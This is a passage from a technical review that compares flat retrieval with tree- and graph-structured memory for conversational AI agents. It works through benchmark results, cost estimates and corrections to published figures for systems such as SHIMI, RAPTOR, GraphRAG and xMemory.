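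Li and colleagues also ran REFIND with the weaker GPT-4o-mini on about 2,800 questions from six tests. It averaged 58.2%, compared with 48.8% for a single BM25 search and 41.8% for the best single vector search. They took the comparison figures from an earlier paper. On questions about single facts that had changed, REFIND scored 62.7% and BM25 scored 48.0%. But REFIND got only 8.8% right when a question required a chain of such facts.

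The full system makes about 2.5 searches and five model calls per question. In later runs on the shorter histories, it took around 41 seconds per question, compared with 14.5 for the version with one search. Storing a new message takes very little compute because BM25 can index it without a model.

How well an agent performs without an index depends on the size of the store. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the same 500 questions about an invented company while increasing the number of documents. The smallest collection already contained the answers, along with misleading documents that covered the right topic but had the wrong version, date or decision. These resemble the outdated facts in an agent's memory. The file-reading agent, which had no index, could list folders, search for an exact string and open files. The scores, out of 100, combine correctness and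 completeness.

| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | Vector search | File-reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 42,587 | 50 million | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

The agent matched BM25 on a corpus of around 10 million tokens but fell far behind at 601 million, where it often failed to find any relevant document. Replacing its file commands with a BM25 search fixed most of these failures. On 150 of the questions at full corpus size, the agent's score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for a single BM25 search. Its token use fell from 895,000 to 101,000 per question.

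A personal memory of one or two million tokens is well below the size at which file reading broke down. But even on the smallest collection, the file-reading agent used 226,000 tokens per question, about twice the length of an entire LongMemEval-S history. An agent with a history that short could use fewer tokens by reading all of it.

Vector search may have done poorly here because the encoder was small, with 0.6 billion parameters, or because company documents are full of exact names, which suit BM25. When Wang and colleagues reworded the questions, BM25 still beat vector search on the smallest collection, by 63.9 to 51.8, but the file-reading agent scored 73.3. Unlike a single BM25 search, an agent can try another word when the first one fails. Three of the researchers also worked on REFIND, so the two studies are not fully independent support for lexical search.

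When an agent runs its own search, it leaves a readable record of the words it tried and the files it opened. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) proposes replacing top-k retrieval with such search operations because people can interpret them. It applies them to one long document full of tables, not to conversations. The record doesn't show why the agent chose those words or ignored a result.

For the dinner question, the agent would have to search for "allergic" without any hint of an allergy. Language models can connect cooking with allergies, so a capable one might do this if instructed to check for restrictions. None of these comparisons used a benchmark of implied memories such as InMind, so they don't measure how often an agent would search for the right word.

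## Remedies that organise memories into trees and graphs

Unlike the changes described so far, trees and graphs add entries such as "foods to avoid" to the store. They group messages under broader headings, or link the people, places and facts in them, and the search can then use these headings and links. For the dinner question, it could go from "food" to "foods to avoid" and then to the peanut allergy.

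| Design | What it adds to the original texts | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| SHIMI | A tree of concepts | Follows branches down from the top |
| RAPTOR | Layers of summaries | Ranks summaries and passages in one list |
| GraphRAG | A graph of entities and summaries of its parts | Starts from an entity, or combines many summaries |
| Dated graphs | Facts with start and end dates | Keeps the facts that were true at a given time |
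| H-MEM | Three layers of headings | Follows pointers from heading to heading |
| HiGMem | Summaries of events | A language model picks messages within an event |
| xMemory | Single facts, sorted into groups | Picks groups and facts, then adds original text |

### How SHIMI stores and finds an entry

SHIMI is the remedy that Helmi proposes for the three complaints. Each node of its tree has a short summary, and the nodes at the bottom hold the stored entries. Suppose the tree has "food" at the top and "dietary needs" below it, and the system has to add a peanut allergy:

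1. The system compares the new entry with the top nodes and picks those that match, here "food".
2. It moves down from there. At each node, a language model compares the node's concept a with the new concept b. It returns 1 if a is broader than b, 0 if they mean the same, and −1 if they are unrelated. "Dietary needs" gets a 1, so the system continues below it, while "restaurants" gets a −1.
3. If a node at the next level already means "peanut allergy", the system attaches the entry to it. Otherwise it creates a new node.
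4. If the parent now has more than T children, the model merges the two most similar ones under a new, broader concept. "Peanut allergy" and "lactose intolerance" could go under "foods to avoid". If the two don't fit together, the system abandons the merge.

The three-way test has no category for a new concept that is broader than the node. If the node is "skiing" and the new entry is "winter sports", the only result the definitions allow is "unrelated", unless the system runs the test again with the two concepts swapped.

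When the system writes broader concepts, it builds a chain of at most L levels, and each level must be shorter than the one below. If wᵢ is the number of words at level i, then

wᵢ₊₁ ≤ γ · wᵢ

With γ = 0.5, "needs meals without peanuts because of an allergy" (eight words) could become "must avoid certain foods" (four) and then "dietary needs" (two). Helmi expects this rule to prevent vague categories, but it only limits length, so the single word "things" would pass at any level.

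A search starts at the top, compares the question with each node's summary, and continues only below nodes whose similarity is at least δ. It collects the entries at the bottom and returns the best k. Suppose the dinner question has a similarity of 0.8 with "food", 0.6 with "dietary needs" and 0.5 with "foods to avoid". The search finds the allergy if δ is 0.5, but misses it if δ is 0.55 because it doesn't continue below "foods to avoid".

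### The cost of adding an entry

Helmi's estimate of 35 model calls for adding an entry to a tree of a million contains an error. A balanced tree with R top nodes, T children per node and d further levels has room for about

n = R · Tᵈ

entries. For R = 5, T = 4 and n = 1,000,000, this gives

d = log(n / R) / log T = log 200,000 / log 4 ≈ 8.8

or about nine levels. Helmi divides log n by log(RT) instead, which gives 4.6, and rounds it up to five. A tree with five levels would have room for only 5 × 4⁵ = 5,120 entries.

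The number of calls in Helmi's formula is

R + ½ · A · T · d(d + 1)

where A is the average number of nodes visited per level, set to 0.5. With d = 5 the result is 5 + 30 = 35, and with d = 9 it is 5 + 90 = 95.

Even the corrected figure is rough. The formula makes the number of comparisons grow with every level, as if the search kept opening more branches, whereas a search that followed exactly one branch would need 5 + 9 × 4 = 41 comparisons. But an average of half a node per level is too low for any search that reaches the bottom, and the formula leaves out the calls that write and merge concepts. Helmi's largest test tree had 2,000 entries, so the experiments don't show how much computation a million entries would need.

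### What SHIMI's experiment can support

Helmi tested accuracy on a simulated marketplace rather than on conversations. The agents in it described similar skills in different words, and Helmi matched 20 queries to them with SHIMI and with an embedding search.

| | SHIMI | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Right result first | 90% (18 of 20) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Mean precision@3 | 92.5% | 68.0% |
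| Interpretability, from 1 to 5 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

A difference of five queries could be chance. In the case most favourable to SHIMI, it answered correctly all 13 queries that the baseline did, plus five more. If neither system were better, the probability of all five favouring the same system would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The evidence is weaker if the baseline correctly answered any query that SHIMI got wrong.

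The precision figures are also odd. Twenty queries with three results each make 60 results, but 68.0% of 60 is 40.8 and SHIMI's 92.5% is 55.5, neither of which is a whole number. The 92.5% could occur if a query returned only two results, but no mix of one, two and three results per query gives exactly 68.0%. That figure may be 68.3% (41 of 60) rounded to a whole number, or an average over several runs, though Helmi doesn't mention repeated runs.

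Helmi chose queries to test "semantic depth" and warns that results may differ on simpler ones. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SHIMI's tree from that of the language model it uses to compare concepts. Jetriever did well with a model and a flat store, so SHIMI's lead could come from the model alone. A fair test would give the same model a flat list of the same entries.

The gap in interpretability is wide, and it makes sense that people prefer a path of named concepts to a bare score. But Helmi doesn't report how many raters there were or whether they knew which system they were rating. The ratings also measure how easy a result was to follow, not whether raters could tell right results from wrong ones.

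### RAPTOR and trees of summaries

Trees of summaries are older than SHIMI and have had far more testing, mostly on books and articles. The best known comes from Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *RAPTOR*. It builds its tree from the bottom up:

1. Split the text into passages of about 100 tokens and compute an embedding for each.
2. Group similar passages into clusters. A passage can belong to several clusters, and the passages in a cluster may come from distant parts of the text.
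3. Have a language model summarise each cluster, and compute an embedding for each summary.
4. Cluster and summarise the summaries in the same way, until no further grouping is possible.

Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways to search the tree. One starts at the top layer, picks the nodes most similar to the question, and repeats the search among their children. The other ranks all passages and summaries together by cosine similarity. The second method did better in a test on 20 documents, so they used it for their main results. They think it works better because it can adjust the mix of detail and overview to suit the question, while the layer-by-layer search always returns the same mix.

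The best version of RAPTOR is therefore a flat index with added summaries. These still remedy the problem of finding patterns across memories, because a single entry summarising the gym, the diet, the cancellation and the move could match "What has changed in my life this year?"

RAPTOR (Sarthi et al., 2024), which retrieves from a tree of summaries built over the original passages, scored 82.6% on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about articles of around 5,000 tokens. The best earlier system had scored 62.3%, but it used a much smaller model to write the answers, and most of the gain probably came from RAPTOR's use of GPT-4. With the encoder and answering model held the same, adding the summaries raised accuracy from 54.9% to 56.6%. On one story, searching all three layers of the tree scored 73.7%, compared with 57.9% for searching only the original passages. These percentages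 are consistent with 14 and 11 correct answers out of 19, a difference of three questions.

*Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, October 2026) repeated the comparison with equal limits on retrieved text. Its version of RAPTOR copies representative sentences into its summaries instead of having a model write them. The paper's own design, NavTree, uses a tree to choose passages but never passes a summary to the answering model. The table shows accuracy on 2,086 QuALITY questions.

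| Search method | 1,024 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.0% | 76.4% |
| Embeddings | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| RAPTOR with copied sentences | 68.1% | 71.3% |
| NavTree | 72.5% | 76.7% |

The summaries made the results worse here, and the best tree only equalled a flat hybrid search. Jayraj and colleagues attribute this to the space summaries take up. On 115 questions, a summary alone produced slightly more correct answers than its best single passage (55.7% against 50.4%, a difference of six questions). But when there is room for ten passages, a summary mostly repeats a passage the search has also found, and it displaces another that would have added new information.

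However, RAPTOR did worse with copied sentences than with summaries. On a smaller set of 369 questions with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it scored 81.0% with copied sentences and 84.3% with summaries by GPT-4o, while NavTree scored 85.4%. With a limit of 256 tokens, RAPTOR with GPT-4o's summaries beat NavTree by 7.5 points. Summaries therefore seem most useful when the prompt has very little space.

A method's score can also depend on how the test counts summaries. Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, asked 113 questions about five books and checked whether each search method found the right chapter. RAPTOR found it for 94.7% of the questions when a summary counted for every chapter it drew on, but for 84.1% when a summary counted only for its main chapter. Flat search found it for 80.5%, so RAPTOR was ahead by four questions under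 the stricter count.

### GraphRAG and questions about a whole collection

Some questions concern a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in these interviews?", and no small set of passages can answer them. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced GraphRAG to answer such questions. A language model first extracts entities and their relationships, which form a graph. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, or groups of closely connected entities, and the model summarises each one.

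Global search has the model write a partial answer from each batch of community summaries, then combine the partial answers. Local search finds the entities most similar to the question, then follows their relationships to related entities, texts and summaries. In the invented memory, a local search for "Northside" could lead from the sign-up to the cancellation, even though only the sign-up contains the word "gym".

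*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) reports that global search gives near-empty answers when a document produces fewer than three or four communities. A new user's memory could easily produce that few.

Answers to such broad questions are hard to score because there is no reference answer. *From Local to Global* therefore had a language model compare pairs of answers on comprehensiveness (how fully an answer covers the question) and diversity (how many perspectives it includes), and checked the results by counting the factual claims in the answers. Global search did better than plain retrieval in these early comparisons. Later studies often use the same two criteria.

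The judge turned out to be unreliable. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) repeated such comparisons with the two answers in reverse order, and the verdicts changed substantially, sometimes to the opposite. The order strongly affected GPT-4o's verdicts and had a smaller effect on GPT-5.4's. The study still found that global search covered more of the collection, while plain retrieval was better at details specific to the question. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) tested three graph methods with new questions and a procedure meant to remove such biases, and found smaller gains than earlier papers had reported. To make judging more reliable, *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) uses five different models as judges, repeats each comparison and takes the majority verdict.

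Most questions to a personal assistant ask for a detail, so GraphRAG's strength in coverage would help with only a few of them.

### Graphs that date their facts

Graphs can also track facts that change. A graph can store a fact as a link, such as "user – lives at – 14 Mill Lane", and attach dates to it. Zep, an agent memory from 2025, does this with its graph engine, Graphiti. According to *Time and Space* (2026), Graphiti records both when a fact was true and when it entered the system, and keeps the original conversation as the source. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Graphiti resolves a contradiction by marking the old fact as expired instead of overwriting it.

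Suppose the user of the invented memory moved on 28 April but mentioned it only on 1 May. The graph would then contain these dates:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives at 14 Mill Lane | Unknown | 28 April | 15 February | 1 May |
| Lives at 9 Harbour Street | 28 April | – | 1 May | – |

A search for the facts that held at time t keeps those with

true from ≤ t < true until

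and treats a missing end date as "still true". For a parcel sent in June, only Harbour Street remains.

The first pair of dates shows that the user lived at Harbour Street on 30 April. The second pair shows that the assistant's records still gave Mill Lane, which explains the mistake if the assistant sent a parcel to the wrong address that day.

Some systems blur this distinction. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), an old fact stops being valid when the system stores its replacement. By that rule, Mill Lane would remain the valid address until 1 May, so a question about 30 April would get the wrong answer.

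This dating scheme doesn't require a graph. Database researchers worked it out long ago, and *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that SQL, the standard database language, has supported it since 2011. The paper's own system gives each memory a permanent node and attaches every version to it, so links to other memories remain valid when the content changes.

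The hard part is recognising that one fact replaces another. Yadav found that updates are about as similar to the original as paraphrases are, so a system needs something other than similarity to decide that "I've cancelled Northside" ends the membership at Northside Gym. The system also has to use the dates when it searches, and Graphiti's default search did not do this in Murshed's test.

One change can also make other facts out of date without mentioning them. After the move, an entry about the nearest pharmacy is probably wrong too. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several works from 2026 on this problem, including StateMem, which records which facts depend on others, and STALE, a study of such implicit conflicts. The links in a graph could help with these conflicts in a way that dates alone do not.

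### H-MEM and HiGMem

H-MEM and HiGMem both organise the messages of a conversation under headings. H-MEM searches the headings by similarity, while HiGMem uses a language model to read them.

*H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) organises memories into four layers: domains, categories, keywords and the conversations themselves. Each heading has pointers to the entries below it. The search picks the *k* most similar domains, then the *k* most similar categories within them, and so on down the layers. For a store with *a* domains and a hundred entries below every heading, Sun and Zeng estimate that a flat search makes *a* × 1,000,000 comparisons, while H-MEM makes about *a* + 300 × *k*. With ten domains and *k* = 10, that is 3,010 comparisons instead of ten million.

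The saving matters little for most personal memories. In *HiGMem*, Cao, He and Tan (2026) timed a vector search over a million messages at about 50 milliseconds, and most personal memories are smaller than that. In Sun and Zeng's own tests, with answering models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, H-MEM had a higher average F1 on LoCoMo than five other methods. With the smallest Qwen model, it scored 30.4, compared with 25.7 for A-Mem, which stores memories as linked notes.

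HiGMem groups messages into events and writes a summary and a list of facts for each. A search first finds the events and messages most similar to the query. A language model then reads the event summaries, predicts which of their messages are worth reading, and filters the combined results.

Cao and colleagues ran a control that most such papers lack. They removed the events, retrieved 100 messages by flat search, and had the same model select from those messages.

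| LoCoMo | F1 | Messages in the final prompt | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.37 | 99.8 | 1.0% |
| Flat search and model selection | 0.46 | 22.7 | 6.5% |
| HiGMem | 0.49 | 8.1 | 19.0% |

Without its hierarchy, HiGMem kept three quarters of its lead over A-Mem. The events mainly made the final selection of messages shorter and more precise. On questions about time, the version without a hierarchy scored slightly higher than the full system (0.37 against 0.34). The full system also scored lower than A-Mem on dialogues from television series with many speakers (0.42 against 0.49), where it selected only about four messages per question.

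### xMemory separates facts before grouping them

xMemory, from February 2026, tries to avoid the loss of detail in summaries. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, argue that conversations repeat themselves so much that a flat search returns several versions of the same thing, while a summary keeps what those versions share and blurs the detail that sets one apart. Their solution is to extract single facts first and group them afterwards.

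The system divides a conversation into segments, each about one event. A language model extracts facts from each segment, with a link back to the source. The airline message would give one fact about the flight and another about the allergy. The system then sorts the facts into groups. For N facts in K groups with sizes n₁ to n_K, it scores the grouping by

f = N² / (K Σ nₖ²) + (1/K) Σ cₖ gₖ

The first term rewards groups of equal size. Twelve facts in three groups of four score 144 / (3 × 48) = 1, while groups of ten, one and one score 144 / (3 × 102) = 0.47. It does not limit group size, since a single group of twelve also scores 1. A separate rule splits any group with more than twelve facts.

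In the second term, cₖ is the average cosine between the facts in a group and the group's centre, so it is high when the facts belong together. The factor gₖ compares groups with one another:

gₖ = exp(−(sₖ − s̄)² / 2σ²)

Here sₖ is the similarity between a group's centre and the nearest other centre, s̄ is the median of these similarities, and σ is their typical distance from that median. The factor is lower for a group that nearly duplicates another and for one that is far from all the others.

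A new fact joins the nearest group if their cosine similarity is above 0.6, and otherwise starts a new one. The system also merges groups that contain a single fact. In the LoCoMo dialogues, 45% of the facts changed groups after being stored. With splitting and merging turned off, F1 fell from 43.98 to 38.59.

A search has two stages. The first picks groups and facts one at a time, favouring those that are similar to the question and cover something earlier picks did not. A third note about omelette pans would add little, so the message about giving up meat has a better chance of being picked.

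The second stage decides how much original text to add. It measures the answering model's uncertainty U, the entropy of its prediction for the next token of the answer, and adds a segment s to the prompt C only if

U(C, q) − U(C ∪ {s}, q) > 0

Suppose the model gives each of the two addresses a probability of 50%, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If the message about the move raises the probability of Harbour Street to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the system includes the message. But the test measures confidence, not correctness, so the entropy would fall by the same amount if the old message raised the probability of Mill Lane to 90%.

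The table gives results for LoCoMo with the model Qwen3-8B. Nemori is another memory that extracts general facts from episodes.

| Method | F1 | Tokens per question | Tokens to build the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 33.54 | 18,536 | 0 |
| Plain retrieval of 20 passages | 36.48 | 8,633 | 0 |
| A-Mem | 37.13 | 9,103 | 1,009,000 |
| Nemori | 40.88 | 7,755 | 381,000 |
| xMemory | 43.98 | 4,711 | 422,000 |

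xMemory also had the highest F1 with two other answering models. It saves 3,922 tokens per question over plain retrieval, so it takes about 108 questions to make up for the cost of building the memory. Hu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simpler retrieval may be preferable when few questions follow.

The new search method accounts for less than half of the improvement. Searching the same stored memory by ordinary similarity gave an F1 of 40.77, which is 4.3 points above plain retrieval, while the full system gained 7.5 points. Adding only the first stage of the new search saved tokens but left F1 almost unchanged at 40.64, and adding only the second raised it to 42.55. Rewriting the history as separate facts therefore seems to matter more than how the system searches the groups.

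The xMemory paper measures redundancy by counting how much retrieved text it takes to cover every content word of the reference answer. Plain retrieval needed 10.8 passages and 1,979 tokens on average, while xMemory needed 5.7 passages and 975 tokens. Shortening plain retrieval's passages with a compression model reduced the tokens to 1,588 but raised the number of passages to 13.3. For questions that need several memories, 12.2% of xMemory's results contained three or more of the answer's words, compared with 6.5% for plain retrieval.

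These figures show that xMemory's results are denser, but they don't directly measure duplication. A passage can also contain a word from the answer without supporting the answer. In a LoCoMo dialogue, for example, many messages mention that Gina lost her job at DoorDash, but the question is when she lost it.

### Failures that organised memories share

A summary can leave out a detail needed to answer a later question. Most of these systems keep the original text, but that only helps if the search reaches it. If the summary above the airline message reads "travel arrangements", a search that follows summaries won't find the allergy mentioned in the message. Singh and Weems compared flat search with a search that first picks chapters by their summaries, using 1,526 questions about 60 novels. The overall scores were nearly equal, at 56.8% for flat search and 55.7% for chapter search. Flat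 search was ahead by 8.6 points on questions about settings, which usually depend on one passage, and chapter search was ahead by 1.9 points on questions about counting events and interpreting meaning. They didn't test whether the differences between question types were statistically significant.

Summaries can also be wrong. Sarthi and colleagues found minor fabrications in about 4% of the summaries they checked, though the errors did not spread to higher layers or noticeably affect the answers.

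A tree search can follow the wrong branch. If it follows a single branch and chooses correctly 95% of the time at each level, its chance of reaching the right entry after d levels is 0.95ᵈ, which is 77% for five levels and 63% for nine. The correction to SHIMI's depth therefore affects its accuracy as well as the computation it needs. To find the right entry 90% of the time with nine levels, the search would have to choose correctly 98.8% of the time at each level. These figures assume the choices are independent, which they probably aren't.

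If a flat search misses an entry, returning more results (a larger k) often recovers it, because the entry is just further down the list. In a tree, returning more entries from the wrong branch doesn't help. Following several branches helps but requires more comparisons. NavTree avoids the problem by running a flat search first and keeping only the branches that lead to the ten highest-ranked passages. SHIMI falls back on embeddings when it finds no matching path, but this doesn't help when it follows a path that looks plausible but is wrong.

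Many memories belong in several places. If a tree puts the peanut allergy only under "health", a search under "food" will miss it, as happens in KITE when a tag is missing. Helmi lists this as a limitation of SHIMI, although SHIMI's insertion procedure can attach an entry under several parents. RAPTOR's clusters overlap, HiGMem lets a message belong to several events, and KITE gives each fact several tags. These methods all depend on a model identifying the right places in advance. Copies in several places also make corrections harder, since the system has to find and change them all.

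Adding a message to a tree or graph may require changes to the existing structure. HiGMem took 15.6 seconds to store each message, compared with 6.4 for A-Mem, and used 21 million tokens to build memories for ten dialogues. RAPTOR has to cluster and summarise again when the text changes. A fixed structure needs less work. Singh and Weems use a book's existing chapters, and could reuse 94% to 99.7% of the embeddings after an edit. Sessions and dates could provide a similar structure for conversations.

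Deleting a memory is also harder in a tree. If the user asks the assistant to forget the allergy, a system with a flat store of original messages can delete or edit one entry. In a tree, the allergy may also appear in a fact, a group heading and several layers of summaries, and the system has to rewrite each of them.

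## How flat and organised memories compare in controlled tests

Papers that propose a tree or graph memory usually report that it beats plain vector search, as the SHIMI and xMemory papers do. These tests compare whole systems, so they don't show whether the organised memory caused the gain.

### What changes along with the memory

A new memory system usually comes with its own way of searching and its own prompt. These are the six constructed memories that Zhou and colleagues compared with raw history in October 2026:

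| System | What it stores | What its search returns |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | Original message pairs and session summaries | 6 entries, regrouped by session |
| A-Mem | A note for each message, with keywords, tags and links | 10 notes and the notes linked to them |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, which later facts can change or delete | 200 facts |
| LightMem | Facts from compressed user messages | 10 facts |
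| SimpleMem | Facts from windows of 20 messages | Results of several planned searches |
| HyperMem | Topics, episodes and facts | 10 topics, 10 episodes and 30 facts, after reranking |

HyperMem also prompts the answering model to reason step by step. If it beats plain search, the cause could be its topics, its reranker, the amount of text it returns or its prompt.

The baseline's encoder matters just as much. Four of the six systems use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder from 2021. With that encoder, plain search over single messages answered 63.2% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly, slightly below LightMem's 64.0%. Switching plain search to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B raised its score by 14.8 points, to 78.0%.

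### Six constructed memories against raw history

Zhou and colleagues used the same open model, Qwen3-30B, to build every memory and write every answer. In their first test, each system kept its own search method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LongMemEval-S and the average score on BEAM-100K, which gives partial credit.

| Memory | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history, Qwen3 encoder | 78.0 | 56.0 |
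| Raw history, MiniLM encoder | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Raw history, user's messages only, Qwen3 encoder | 72.0 | 55.9 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 |

Raw history led by 14.0 points on LongMemEval-S but by only 2.3 on BEAM-100K, where the stronger encoder made no difference. The test was also somewhat unfair to A-Mem, SimpleMem and HyperMem, because their own prompts leave out the date of the question. This probably led them to answer some questions wrongly, such as those about what happened two months ago.

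The second test removed these differences. It used the same prompt for every system and kept each system's stored memory fixed, while combining eight search methods with eight budgets for the amount of retrieved text, for 64 combinations. Raw history remained the strongest overall on both benchmarks. Some constructed memories came close when the budget was a small number of entries, but they often fell further behind when it was set in tokens.

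For one of these combinations, the Qwen3 encoder with 1,000 tokens, the researchers broke the scores down by type of question:

| Benchmark and type of question | Questions | Best raw history | Best constructed memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, facts that changed | 72 | 88.9 | 79.2 | −9.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, several sessions | 121 | 74.4 | 69.4 | −5.0 |
| LongMemEval-S, unanswerable | 30 | 70.0 | 76.7 | +6.7 |
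| BEAM-100K, several sessions | 40 | 65.5 | 55.4 | −10.1 |
| BEAM-100K, summarisation | 40 | 51.6 | 45.1 | −6.5 |
| BEAM-100K, order of events | 40 | 36.0 | 37.0 | +1.0 |
| BEAM-100K, contradictions | 40 | 53.8 | 56.2 | +2.4 |
| BEAM-100K, unanswerable | 40 | 61.2 | 76.2 | +15.0 |

Each figure for constructed memory is the best of six systems, while each figure for raw history is the best of only three versions, so chance slightly favours constructed memory. Raw history still led on changed facts and on information from several sessions, both of which constructed memories are supposed to handle well. It also led on summarisation, the question type closest to abstraction. The summarisation lead amounts to less than three of the 40 questions, so it is weak evidence that raw history is better, but it does not support the claim that organised memories are better.

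Constructed memory did best on unanswerable questions, where the model should decline to answer. The gains were two questions on LongMemEval-S, from SimpleMem, and six on BEAM-100K, from HyperMem. A system can also score well on these questions by retrieving less. In a later test, every system scored 100% on BEAM-100K's unanswerable questions when the prompt contained no memories.

With Qwen3-1.7B, a small answering model, a constructed memory led on LongMemEval-S at every token budget, but with the larger models it led only at 200 tokens, enough for about two of the user's messages.

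One objection is that a 30-billion-parameter model may build poor memories. The researchers rebuilt all six systems' memories for BEAM-100K with GPT-4o mini, and Mem0's score rose from 42.7 to 54.2. The other five scores changed by at most 5.4 points in either direction, and none of the six systems overtook raw history. A newer model, or a newer version of Mem0 than the one they tested, could still close the two-point gap between Mem0 and raw history.

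### Oracle retrieval

A constructed memory can fail because the needed information was lost when the memory was built, or because the search didn't find it. Oracle retrieval separates these two causes by skipping the search. Each answer in BEAM-100K is labelled with the messages that support it. For raw history, Zhou and colleagues put exactly those messages in the prompt. For each constructed memory, they traced the messages to the entries built from them and used those entries instead.

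A low oracle score suggests that the memory lost information. If the oracle score is high but the score in normal use is much lower, the problem is probably the search.

| Memory | Oracle score, all questions | Oracle score, summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history, all messages | 77.7 | 75.5 |
| Raw history, user's messages only | 73.3 | 43.0 |
| MemoryBank | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| A-Mem | 78.8 | 69.8 |
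| LightMem | 68.5 | 43.1 |
| SimpleMem | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| Mem0 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| HyperMem | 55.0 | 51.0 |

MemoryBank and A-Mem kept the information needed, but their best scores with a real search were 21 to 22 points below their oracle scores, which were measured with the right entries placed in the prompt. Raw history had a similar gap, so search limits both flat and organised memories. The other four systems fell well short even in the oracle test. On questions about changed facts, Mem0 had an oracle score of 32.5, compared with 72.5 for raw history, although updating facts is one of its main functions.

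MemoryBank and A-Mem, the two systems that lost nothing, are also the only two that keep the original messages. MemoryBank stores them next to its summaries, and A-Mem stores them inside its notes. Their results therefore show that adding summaries or links doesn't harm the stored information, but not that a model can safely replace the messages with its own text.

LightMem stores nothing the assistant said. In the table, raw history scores 4.4 points lower without the assistant's messages, so this omission accounts for almost half of LightMem's 9.2-point shortfall. On summarisation it accounts for the whole shortfall, since LightMem scores 43.1 and raw history with only the user's messages scores 43.0.

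Oracle scores are not strict ceilings, because the tracing is imprecise. An entry from SimpleMem traces back to a window of 20 messages, and one from HyperMem to a whole session. The prompt therefore includes many entries unrelated to the question, which may have lowered both systems' scores.

### LightMem with different searches and budgets

The same four researchers had tested LightMem on its own in July. In *Reproducing LightMem*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 444 LongMemEval-S questions and left out the 56 about what the assistant had said, which LightMem cannot answer. They first repeated the original comparison and got a similar result. LightMem's best configuration scored 70.7%, and raw history scored 67.3%.

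They then tried 11 search methods on the same LightMem store. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% with BM25 to 75.5% with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. With the same method and number of results, searching the raw history was usually more accurate than searching LightMem. LightMem was consistently more accurate with only two methods, one of which was the encoder from the original LightMem paper.

LightMem's entries are shorter than the original messages, so more of them fit in a prompt. At about 330 tokens per question, LightMem led by 5.5 points on average over the 11 methods. The lead shrank at 500 tokens and disappeared at about 935. In the October results, constructed memory also did best when the prompt had very little room.

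In the oracle test, raw history scored 89.0% and LightMem 77.7%. An ordinary search over the raw messages with SPLADE-v3, a model that learns weights for words, reached 78.8%. Searching the raw history therefore scored slightly higher than giving LightMem the right entries.

LightMem used about 120,000 tokens and 117 model calls to build the memory for each history, and saved 374 tokens per question. It would take about 321 questions about the same history to save as many tokens as the build used. LightMem uses relatively few tokens compared with other systems. In the October study, A-Mem used 2.7 million tokens and took more than three and a half hours per LongMemEval-S history.

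### Three stored forms and three searches

Zhou and colleagues tested finished systems, which differ in many ways. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) built simplified versions that differ only in what they store, and searched each in three ways. The table shows the percentage of 1,540 LoCoMo questions that GPT-5-mini answered correctly when given five retrieved entries.

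| Stored form | Cosine | BM25 | Both, reranked by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, three messages per entry | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Original text did best in two of the three columns and needed no model calls to build the memory. Summaries did best under BM25, perhaps because a summary of a whole session contains more of the words a question might use.

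Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters far more than the stored form, changing accuracy by 20 points compared with 3 to 8. Their table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The 20 points come mostly from BM25's poor results, and under BM25 the stored form changes accuracy by 13.3 points. Without BM25, the stored form changes accuracy by 7.8 points and the search method by only 3.2 to 5.1. The comparison also gave each method five entries regardless of length, so the amount of text varied.

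They attribute most wrong answers to retrieval. Only 4% to 8% of questions had a relevant entry in the prompt and were still answered wrongly. But they also count it as a retrieval failure when the memory never stored the detail. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study by Long and colleagues that reached the opposite conclusion, finding that agents often answered wrongly even with the right fact in the prompt. The share of errors caused by retrieval evidently depends on the questions and the model.

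### Graphs and trees over the same material

None of these tests isolates the effect of the links in a graph. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its flat index holds summaries, facts and keywords that a model extracted from each session. Its graph holds entities such as people and things, each with a description that grows as new sessions mention that entity. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o-mini builds the memories and GPT-4o answers the questions.

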